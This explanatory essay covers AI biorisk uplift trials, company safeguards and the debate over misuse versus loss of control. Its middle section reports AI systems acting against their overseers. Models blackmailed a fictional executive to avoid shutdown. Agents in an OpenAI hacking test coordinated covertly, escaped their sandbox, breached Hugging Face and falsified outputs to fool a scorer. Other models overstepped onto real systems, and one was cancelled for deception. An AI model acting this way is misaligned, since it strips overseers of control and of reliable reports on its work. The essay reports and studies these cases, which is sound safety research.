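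Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly divided 153 novices into two groups. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They worked for four hours a day over eight weeks, with no teacher, on five tasks that imitated the steps of making a virus, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

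The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal.

These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference. A panel of experts and superforecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to succeed. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the work. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in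 the AI group than in the other group. Active Site describes the results as a positive trend in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. As the weeks passed, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. On the one task with enough successes to check, those who used AI most did no better than the others.

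The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, which made the participants' work easier. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. On the other hand, they had only eight weeks, four hours' training in using AI, and models that are now well over a year old. METR reports that the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, so researchers can't simply repeat it for every new model.

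### Whether hands-on skill is the real obstacle

Some people read the Active Site result as evidence that the public is protected more by would-be attackers' lack of hands-on skill than by their lack of information. Biologists call this skill tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. A model can explain how to keep cells free of contamination, but it can't steady someone's hands or see what a healthy sample looks like unless the user shows it one.

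A later analysis of the same trial weakens this reading. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Christopher Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used the AI group's chats and notebooks to examine where people went wrong on one of the hardest tasks. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right materials from a list and the right way to combine them, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original count suggested that 56 people had chosen suitable materials, but the new analysis found that many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

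The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore about 41% among people who had the right plan. These 29 may have been more capable than the others, so the figure could be too high for novices generally. But it means that bad advice from the models was a serious obstacle, and bad advice is easier to fix than poor manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they expect newer models to give more uplift. Nobody has yet published a trial of that size with those models.

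*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people who work on biosecurity rely too much on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Active Site's results partly support this. More than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. However, few participants in either group completed the full sequence, so learning one basic skill doesn't mean that someone can carry out a whole project.

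How much AI can help depends on which step is hardest. In the table's invented example, an attacker has to complete three steps, and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

| | Making a sound plan | Getting materials and equipment | Doing the laboratory work | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 20% | 5% | 0.5% |
| AI makes planning perfect | 100% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
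| AI triples success in the laboratory | 50% | 20% | 15% | 1.5% |
| AI does both | 100% | 20% | 15% | 3% |

Even a perfect planner only doubles the chance of success here, because people could already plan fairly well. This is why high scores on knowledge tests can coexist with modest results in the laboratory. But moderate help at several steps compounds. If AI made six times as many people capable of an attack, as in the last row, the yearly chance of an attack in the earlier example of a million capable people would rise from 9.5% to about 45%.

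Even if models can explain how to build a weapon, getting the materials and a laboratory may remain an obstacle. However, experts who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic considered it very strong at logistics. Automation could also reduce the need for laboratory skill. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out by itself, using harmless organisms. A simulation can't show whether a real experiment would work, and an attacker would still need access to automated laboratory equipment.

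Results vary at the planning stage too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that models had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a design from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

### People who already have the skills

Novices are the easiest people to recruit for studies and have the most to learn from AI, but trained biologists may be more dangerous users. They already have the hands-on skill and perhaps a laboratory, and AI could supply the expertise they lack from neighbouring fields. No published laboratory trial seems to have measured how much AI helps them.

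Anthropic tested part of this question by giving five teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease, with help from Mythos 5.1. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had biologists from other fields. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team without specialists beat one of them on every measure. Five teams are far too few for a firm conclusion, but the exercise suggests that AI can replace some specialised knowledge when its users are scientists.

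The limited evidence from real use also involves trained people. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases of scientists using Claude for research that it considered risky (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). These are only the cases the company found and chose to publish, and risky research does not prove that the scientists intended to make a weapon. There are also far fewer experts than novices and, if Amodei is right, experts are less likely to attack. AI that helped only experts would therefore add fewer but more capable potential attackers.

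### What the companies' safeguards reveal

AI companies have to act before the research is complete, and their precautions are evidence of how dangerous they think their models are. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.

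Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5.1, a document about the model's abilities and risks, in September 2026. The company treats the model as having reached the lower threshold, although it is not certain that the model has. It judges the remaining catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible" with safeguards in place. It concludes that the model has not reached the higher threshold, because the model produces few new ideas, shows poor judgement and tends to make mistakes that only an expert would notice. Biology experts gave the model's help a median score of two out of four, which means it saved them a meaningful amount of time. Two of the three chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it zero.

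With so few experts and such different scores, the conclusion relies heavily on Anthropic's own judgement. That judgement had already become harder by June, when Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic decided that the next model, Mythos 5.2, did not reach the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees, but he asks what result would have changed the decision and doubts that present methods would reveal that a model was about to become dangerous.

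OpenAI also puts GPT-6.2 Astra in its "High" category for biological and chemical abilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The restrictions that follow from such ratings inconvenience customers, though the ratings themselves might be good publicity. Anthropic gives the public a version of its best model with strong biology safeguards and makes organisations doing biomedical research apply for a less restricted one, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In August it kept its ban on biology work that could also serve harmful purposes, but removed about 85% of the biology blocks on an earlier public model, Claude Fable 5, because too many harmless questions had triggered them, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The amount a company blocks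 is therefore only a rough guide to the danger it sees.

Safeguards also reduce the uplift attackers get in practice, but by an uncertain amount. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from models despite the safeguards. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested without its outer filters, refused only about 2% of requests for help evading biosecurity checks, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI corrected this before release, and versions with the full safeguards refused every request throughout the tests.

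### From mass casualties to extinction

Even the most successful volunteer in these trials finished with only a small quantity of a harmless virus. Someone who wanted to kill millions would need enough of a dangerous virus and a way to spread it before health authorities could respond. Killing everyone would also require reaching communities that had isolated themselves, which was the main obstacle in RAND's study of disease. Anthropic's thresholds don't address that last step, because both refer to catastrophic harm, which most of humanity might survive.

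The lower threshold is more relevant to mass casualties than to extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh doubts that a natural pandemic would cause extinction, which suggests that enabling more people to copy a known disease would put many lives at risk but probably not the species. A disease that threatened everyone would presumably have to be new, and designing it would require original research. Testers still find the models weak at original work. Mythos 5.1, for example, tended to return to the same design however they phrased the request.

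Better AI help for novices would mainly increase the number of attacks. The share of attacks that kill everyone might fall, because the additional attackers would be less skilled and would mostly copy existing weapons. Ten times as many successful attacks could therefore kill far more people while raising the chance of extinction by much less than a factor of ten. A model that could replace the world's leading weapons scientists might also increase the share of attacks that kill everyone.

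## How far AI systems act against their operators' wishes

The case for expecting an AI to seize power mostly concerns systems nobody has built yet. But researchers can already look for evidence of two of its predictions: that training will give AI systems aims their makers did not intend, and that the systems will get round people's controls to achieve those aims. Some of the evidence comes from staged experiments with an invented company, staff and stakes. The rest comes from incidents in 2026 that affected real organisations' computers.

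### Staged experiments

In the best-known experiments, from 2025, Anthropic put its model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company. In one run, after reading emails suggesting it would be shut down, the model threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post reports that blackmail and similar misconduct appeared in as many as 96% of the scenarios tested, and that other companies' models behaved similarly. The misconduct was most likely when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals.

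Anthropic now attributes the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to survive, and says newer models no longer do it, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The blackmail looks like the self-preservation that the power-seeking argument predicts, but if Anthropic is right, the model was following a familiar plot and had not necessarily worked out that it needed to stay switched on to reach its goal. Although the harm would be the same either way, the difference matters for predicting what models will do, because developers can train a model out of imitating a story more easily than out of a strategy that helps with almost any task.

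Anthropic describes newer, less dramatic staged cases in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript, sometimes to protect another model or influence an evaluation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known incident began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to leave one another messages, got online, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and part of OpenAI's own research network. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, and it was running with reduced safeguards.

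The trouble started on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Later that month, a team at OpenAI saw messages and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the next problem did not know how significant these were. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new message board by 8 July. OpenAI's security alarms led to an investigation only on 19 July, the day agents gained full control of one of its research clusters.

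OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without hacking, but believed an automatic scorer would read their records and reject the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about this scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the records, so they could have passed by submitting the answer they already had.

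The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their instructions. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents refused to take part, and one vetoed another's plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulative. But more than 90% of the 533 agents already using the board before the attack joined in. METR found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

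In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified command outputs, apparently as small tests of a way to fool the scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people, but it relied on AI to read most of the material, so it may have missed other signs. Its agreement with OpenAI also excluded two important questions: how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

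Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. This behavior is consistent with the power-seeking argument, though it may not be what the argument would lead one to expect, because survival in that argument is a means to an end. Several of the volunteers also thought they had already lost their chance of passing. The agents' interest in resources fits the argument better. Among 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack, an AI classifier found that 66 had a broader interest in obtaining login details or shared computing infrastructure.

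Most of the attackers' 17,600 recorded actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had only simulated its destructive commands to the company's cloud systems.

### Anthropic's incidents and a cancelled model

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. The exercises, built by an outside partner, described the environment as a simulation with no internet connection, but Claude had been given internet access by mistake. This only partly excuses the models, because when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely. However, Anthropic also found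 that the models stuck to the exercise, did not hide what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Four cases in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but the search deliberately included a lot of material unrelated to hacking. The first three cases came from about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. Nobody knows in how many of these runs Claude had an opportunity to attack a real system, so neither figure is the chance that it will do so when it can.

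The second group of cases is milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data and got round the limits of one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and recalled "seeing someone matching the description". Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier ones. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed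 Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

All these incidents happened in tests or inside the companies, so they say little about how often agents overstep when customers use them.

OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, shows that more capable models do not automatically become more obedient. The evidence comes from test results rather than an accident. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than the previous model at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting its own actions.

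The tests caught the problem before release. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI with acting on the results but objects that a private company should not be the one to decide.

### Why models cheat

Incidents show that AI agents can misbehave, but not how often they do. When companies run agents in large numbers, even very rare misconduct matters. If, hypothetically, one agent in 10,000 would break the rules without encouragement, a test with 30,000 agents would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such agent. Misconduct can also spread. In July, a single agent among the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched set up the main message board, and hundreds of others then did things they might never have tried alone.

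A model may behave well in a test because it aims to do what people want, or because it has learned to do whatever earns a good mark. Both motives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader, the automatic process that marks the model's work, rewards what people want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, further trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Any difference in the copies' behaviour then showed how much they were guided by what the grader rewarded.

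Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

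The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version could be very honest, but only if it believed honesty would earn a good mark. In separate tests, the two versions mentioned the grader in about 31% of their written reasoning but acted to please it in about 40% of cases. People who read only a model's reasoning would therefore miss some of this behavior.

The public never used these versions of o3, and safety training might have changed the result. Højmark and colleagues also cannot tell whether a model seeks high marks for their own sake or to protect some other aim, such as avoiding changes to itself. The second kind of model is closer to the one people fear, since it would have no reason to behave once graders lost their power over it.

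The study also helps explain what happened in July. Pleasing the grader works across many kinds of training task, so training tends to strengthen it. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to its internal model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that training then reinforced this behaviour.

### Early signs or ordinary errors

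Some people see the incident as an ordinary error because OpenAI had told the agents to hack. Shea-Blymyer, an expert quoted in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, compares it to telling a student to "do bad things," shutting them in a room, and returning after the weekend to find the room empty. Many of the tasks could not be solved, and the agents had no good way to stop. Most of the usual protections were off. OpenAI later found that its normal product instructions and controls could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. If its monitoring of agents' reasoning had been running, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic's cases also resulted from a faulty test setup, not from a model deciding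 to break out.

Others think these explanations overlook the main problem. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gives her personal view that the attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also uses the words "warning shot", but *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the company for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

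The two readings overlap. Carlsmith argues that an ordinary task can be enough to make an AI seek power, so the failure could begin with a tool that overdoes its job. To pass an exam, the July agents sought access, pooled their work, tried to tamper with the process that judged them, and overrode their own objections.

The incident is also partly consistent with Boudry's claim that AI systems have only narrow, short-lived goals. Nothing in it suggests that the agents had goals beyond the test. But some agents stopped working on their own tasks to gather resources for the group. The agent that started the message board also passed its notes to a newer agent with more time left, so the project outlasted the agents that began it.

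Later models should help show which interpretation is right. If the misconduct disappears once tasks are solvable and safeguards are on, it was mostly the result of bad engineering. If companies train it out and it returns in subtler forms, the people who fear loss of control will have been right about something important. Good test results alone cannot settle the question, because a model that had learned to please graders would also do well.

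### What still separates these incidents from extinction

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published in February, concluded that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control, though they are improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Anthropic (2025) had argued similarly that its models from the summer of 2025 did not pose a significant risk of taking actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. After July, OpenAI wrote that today's capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the safety report uses "loss of control" only for cases with no clear way to regain control. OpenAI lost control of its agents for days or weeks, but then stopped the tests and restricted access to the model.

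Extinction would require much more, including most of the capabilities on RAND's list.

| What extinction would require | What the 2026 incidents involved |
|---|---|
| An aim that killing people would serve, or indifference to their deaths | Agents trying to complete tasks, with no sign of wanting to hurt anyone |
| The ability to keep running when people try to stop it | Agents that depended on the companies' computers and stopped when their runs ended |
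| Deceiving people for as long as the plan takes | Frequent evasion of automatic checks, but little effort to deceive humans |
| Defeating people who fight back | Agents that lost their access once Hugging Face shut them out |
| Control of weapons, factories or other physical systems | Access to servers, data and websites |
| Machines that can do without people and reach the last survivors | Nothing comparable |

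Better models would probably weaken the second, third and fourth of these barriers even if nobody intended it, because the skills involved are also useful for ordinary work. The first barrier depends on what models learn in training, which METR's inquiry did not cover.

The table also makes the companies' ability to stop the agents in July look more reassuring than it was. A large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. OpenAI's alarms did not go off for another week.

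## Whether misuse or loss of control is the greater danger

Making AI more obedient lowers the chance that a system acts on its own, but it can raise the chance that somebody uses one to do harm. An AI that did exactly what its operators asked would not have broken into Hugging Face on its own, but it would have been very good at breaking in if an operator had wanted it to. How people weigh the two dangers therefore affects which research they support and who they think should have the most capable models.

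### The same questions for both

| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Whose intent it takes | At least one person who wants to kill, or will risk mass death for something else | No person's, since an AI's aims can be enough |
| How capable the AI must be | Able to supply the skills an attacker lacks | Able to defeat people who resist, and eventually to do without them |
| Who must fail | Safeguards and defences fail to stop one willing user | One developer loses control and nobody regains it |
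| Warning beforehand | Purchases, failed attempts, smaller attacks | Misconduct in tests, unless the AI hides it |
| Likely end | Many deaths with survivors, or a dictatorship | Disempowerment, or extinction if the AI has reason to kill people or let them die |

Misuse could come first, because a human attacker already has a motive and can act physically, so the AI only has to fill gaps in knowledge. An uncontrolled AI would have to meet all of RAND's requirements by itself or persuade people to help.

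The two dangers also differ in how many people or companies could cause them. In the earlier example, a million capable people who each had a one in ten million chance of attacking produced a yearly risk of 9.5%. Five developers who each had a 2% chance of losing control of a dangerous system would produce almost the same risk, about 9.6%. Five companies are few enough for inspectors to visit, unlike a million people, but this advantage would disappear if equally capable models spread.

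Misuse and loss of control could both happen without warning. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* compares a sudden AI takeover to the 1973 coup in Chile. Six months before the coup, President Allende's coalition won 44% of the vote, up from 36% in 1970, and nothing in the result suggested that the army would seize power. Human attackers can also hide their plans, but they usually have to obtain materials and practise, which the police may detect.

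The biggest disagreement is about how a loss of control would end. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone, whereas *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for a wider range of outcomes, including some in which people survive but no longer matter.

Which danger is greater depends on how likely each kind of catastrophe is and how likely it would be to kill everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a misuse catastrophe is 20% and the chance of an AI takeover is 2%. If one misuse catastrophe in 1,000 kills everyone, and one takeover in four does, the chance of extinction is 0.02% from misuse and 0.5% from loss of control. If both were equally likely to kill everyone, misuse would be ten times as likely to cause extinction. Someone can therefore expect misuse to cause more catastrophes and still consider loss of control the greater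 extinction risk.

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which Forethought published as a rough research note, argues that a person who used AI to seize the world might be a worse ruler than an AI. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in people, whereas developers try to reward AI for good behaviour. People willing to seize the world are also likely to be worse than average, and some would be vengeful or sadistic. An AI that took over would probably be worse than the average AI too, because part of its training must have failed. The note leans towards the view that AI rule would be less bad, but it acknowledges that future systems trained mostly on automated tasks may care more about success than kindness.

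That comparison is about how good the future would be. The answer may be different for extinction, because a human dictator would still be alive and would probably want subjects.

### An obedient AI as a weapon

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine a dilemma about superintelligence, which they call artificial general intelligence. A misaligned system may take power from humanity, while an aligned one gives its designers or users the means to dominate everyone else. Misuse on this scale seems to require at least some alignment, because people could hardly carry out a long plan with an AI that wouldn't follow it.

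Like Grace, some critics doubt that a misaligned AI would necessarily seek power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that an AI able to do many things at once could gather power while pursuing its goal directly, and that an AI guided by habits instead of a single goal might learn the habit of seeking power. But they accept that systems built on habits or limited goals might be misaligned without posing much risk of a takeover.

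The other half of the dilemma comes from the philosopher Simon Friederich, Boudry's co-author, who argued in 2023 that a fully aligned AI does what its operators want, "whatever that is". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this doesn't follow from the definition alone, because it depends on whose wishes count. An AI that took everyone's interests into account would have no outsiders to harm. They conclude that there is no strict dilemma, but there may still be a tradeoff in practice, depending on the methods developers use.

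In the main method, learning from feedback, people or another AI rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Another method, representation engineering, changes a model's behaviour by inserting patterns that represent ideas such as honesty into its internal activity. Someone could also use either method to make a model less honest or more willing to do harm. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, the inventors of one form of feedback training acknowledged in 2022 that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

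The danger of misuse depends on how much access people have to a model. Any user can try to trick it with a cleverly worded request, but retraining it takes more access, and changing its internal activity takes more still. Its designers can do all three, and a government could force them to turn a safe system into a dangerous one.

Some safety goals make misuse easier. A corrigible AI lets people change its goals, so they can fix mistakes, but a thief or a dictator could also give it new orders. Similarly, an AI that keeps up with its owner's changing wishes is more useful to a plotter than one whose goals only match the owner's wishes today. The second kind may become misaligned when the owner's wishes change.

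This evidence shows how alignment methods could help someone misuse AI, but not how much the methods add to the risk. Feedback training also teaches models to refuse dangerous requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung looked at only a few methods and call the matter speculative. They saw no compelling reason to expect companies to learn to prevent misuse, since users kept getting around the safeguards. More recently, GPT-6.2 Astra's full safeguards held up in SecureBio's tests, which suggests that companies can do better with models they keep on their own servers.

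Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have more hope for social measures, because many of them reduce both dangers. Examples include slowing the race between companies and countries, having outsiders assess risks before a release, making developers liable for harm and checking who their customers are. They think such measures affect misuse more than a sudden takeover, because institutions can do little once somebody has released an AI that is able and determined to overpower humanity. Institutions could still prevent people from gradually handing over power to AI.

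They do not recommend giving up on alignment, which could be worth pursuing even if it always made misuse easier, depending on the size of each effect. They favour more research on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it, and on ways to limit the harm an untrusted system can do. They also want evaluators to test what a model's designers and people who steal it could do with it, as well as what ordinary users could do.

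### Friederich's alternative to obedience

Friederich thinks the two dangers also differ in how long they last. The danger from misalignment is greatest during the transition to very capable AI, and would mostly disappear once people knew how to align it. The danger from obedient AI would last as long as the AI did, because a kind owner could become cruel or lose power to someone crueller.

Suppose the transition carries a one-time 10% risk of catastrophe, after which obedient AI carries a 0.5% risk every year. The cumulative risk from obedient AI would reach 10% after about 21 years and 39% after a century. These figures are invented, but they show how a small yearly risk can eventually exceed a larger one-time risk. The yearly risk could fall if people used AI to improve their defences.

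Friederich would not be reassured if only elected leaders had obedient AI, since that would be like giving them a police force that put their wishes above the law. He tentatively suggests AI that obeys no particular person, but respects human rights and resists anyone who tries to take it over, somewhat as a constitutional court does. This would make misuse by a would-be dictator harder, but it would also mean accepting some loss of control, because people might be unable to correct the AI if it misunderstood those rights.

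### Who should have the most capable models

The dispute is sharpest over open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone can then run or change the model, and the developer can't take it back. According to Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made one open model far more helpful with dangerous biology.

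According to the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, openness lets "the most careless person in the world" set the pace of AI research, but it also prevents anyone from gaining too much power as the sole owner of advanced AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that open models help independent researchers study safety.

Fear of misuse can support opposite policies. Someone who fears a lone killer has reason to keep capable models away from the public, while someone who fears a dictator has reason to make them widely available. Those who fear an uncontrolled AI may prefer a few careful developers, but this helps only if competition doesn't make those developers careless.

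Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) prioritizes the danger of concentrated power. It opposes both restricting advanced AI to "the blessed few" and giving more control to a supposedly good AI, which would rule out something like Friederich's court. It accepts narrow safety restrictions that address specific, measurable risks. This approach protects people from an unaccountable elite but offers less protection from a danger that nobody can measure until it is too late.

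Fear of misuse by a rival can also make loss of control more likely. Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?* contrasts a "caution" frame, in which the main danger is building powerful AI too hastily, with a "competition" frame, in which the main concern is who builds it. People who adopt the competition frame may rush to help their own side win. Another Cold Takes post raises the concern that people will choose this frame because it is easier to understand.

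If extinction were the only concern, the case for keeping dangerous models in a few hands would be stronger, since even a brutal dictatorship would probably leave survivors. But those few would still have to keep control of their AI, and most people also want to avoid living under a dictator.

### Cases that belong under both headings

In the Future of Life Institute's essay, a character called Dr. Amoral downloads the plans for an advanced AI, runs it on a supercomputer and makes humanity redundant. Dr. Amoral is reckless, but someone who wanted everyone dead could do the same on purpose. They wouldn't need to know how to make a weapon, and the AI wouldn't need to escape. Better alignment methods might not help, because the person could choose a system without them. As with misuse, the chance of someone releasing such an AI would depend on how many people were willing to do it, but the number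 of deaths would depend on what the AI did next.

An AI could recruit people, as Sable does, and its helpers might share its aims, want the money or not know whom they were working for. Customer checks could catch a helper buying dangerous equipment, whether the idea came from the helper or the AI, but the AI could then hire someone else. Recruiting people could also make an AI dangerous before it had robots of its own.

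A state might also lose control of a weapon it meant to use. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes pathways in which people deliberately put a capable AI into a critical system and then lose control of that system. This can happen without the AI taking power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that disruption alone can be enough, as when automated weapons escalate a war faster than leaders can stop it. Rules against criminal misuse wouldn't prevent such a war, because the government would consider its weapons legitimate. Alignment might not prevent it either, because the war could escalate even if every weapon did what its makers had asked.

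Even a less exotic danger can be hard to classify. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from many documents, classifies descriptions of AI concentrating power and wealth as intentional in 35% of cases, unintentional in 33%, and neither in 31%. *TASRA* (2023) avoids part of this problem by first sorting risks by whether a single group is accountable for the technology. For the runaway weapon, that group would usually be the state that built it, whatever the state had intended.

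### Whether the distinction still matters once the capability exists

Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, thinks the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether people or machines wield it. He treats loss of control as a special case of too much concentrated destructive power. He thinks the focus on rogue AI has misled both sides. People who find rogue AI implausible dismiss the risk of extinction altogether, while people who take it seriously work on alignment, which makes AI easier to sell and so speeds up its development.

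He compares aligning an AI to making matches that can't start a fire. Societies protect themselves from fire with safer materials, inspections and detectors, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. He wants similar protection against dangerous technology but recognises that it often depends on surveillance, which gives power to whoever is watching, so a defence against lone killers could also help a dictator.

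Nielsen is right that the attacker's identity makes little difference to some precautions, such as the pandemic surveillance that Vermeer recommends. In an EA Forum comment on *ASI existential risk*, a reader objects that such defences only buy time, whereas an aligned superintelligence could provide lasting safety. Nielsen doubts that this safety would last long, because other people would build systems without the safeguards.

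The distinction matters more when people decide which AIs they can trust to help. If one user in a million used an obedient AI to commit murder, everyone else's AI could help find the attacker and protect the victims. If the AI itself had dangerous aims, other copies might share them, and people might have no capable AI to help them. Police can also arrest a human attacker, while an AI with many copies could keep looking for survivors. Nielsen's argument is therefore more convincing about disasters that kill millions than about extinction.

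## How an extinction scenario can be made checkable

Nobody can directly test the prediction that AI will kill everyone, but it depends on many smaller claims, some of which people can test now. Researchers have divided extinction scenarios into steps and put dates on them, and AI companies have named abilities that should trigger precautions once a model has them.

### The pathway-and-barrier method

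Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, describe a route from AI to extinction as a chain of events:

1. an AI system, or someone using one, starts something hazardous;
2. it has serious effects in the real world;
3. the effects spread widely;
4. people fail to stop them;
5. civilisation as a whole suffers a catastrophe;
6. people fail to preserve or rebuild what they need to survive;
7. humanity dies out.

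A barrier is anything that can stop the process at one of these steps, such as an alert security team or a remote community that grows its own food. The order of the steps can vary, since some may happen together and the last people might die during the catastrophe itself.

Every move from one step to the next needs its own evidence. Blocking an essential step stops that route, but others may remain open.

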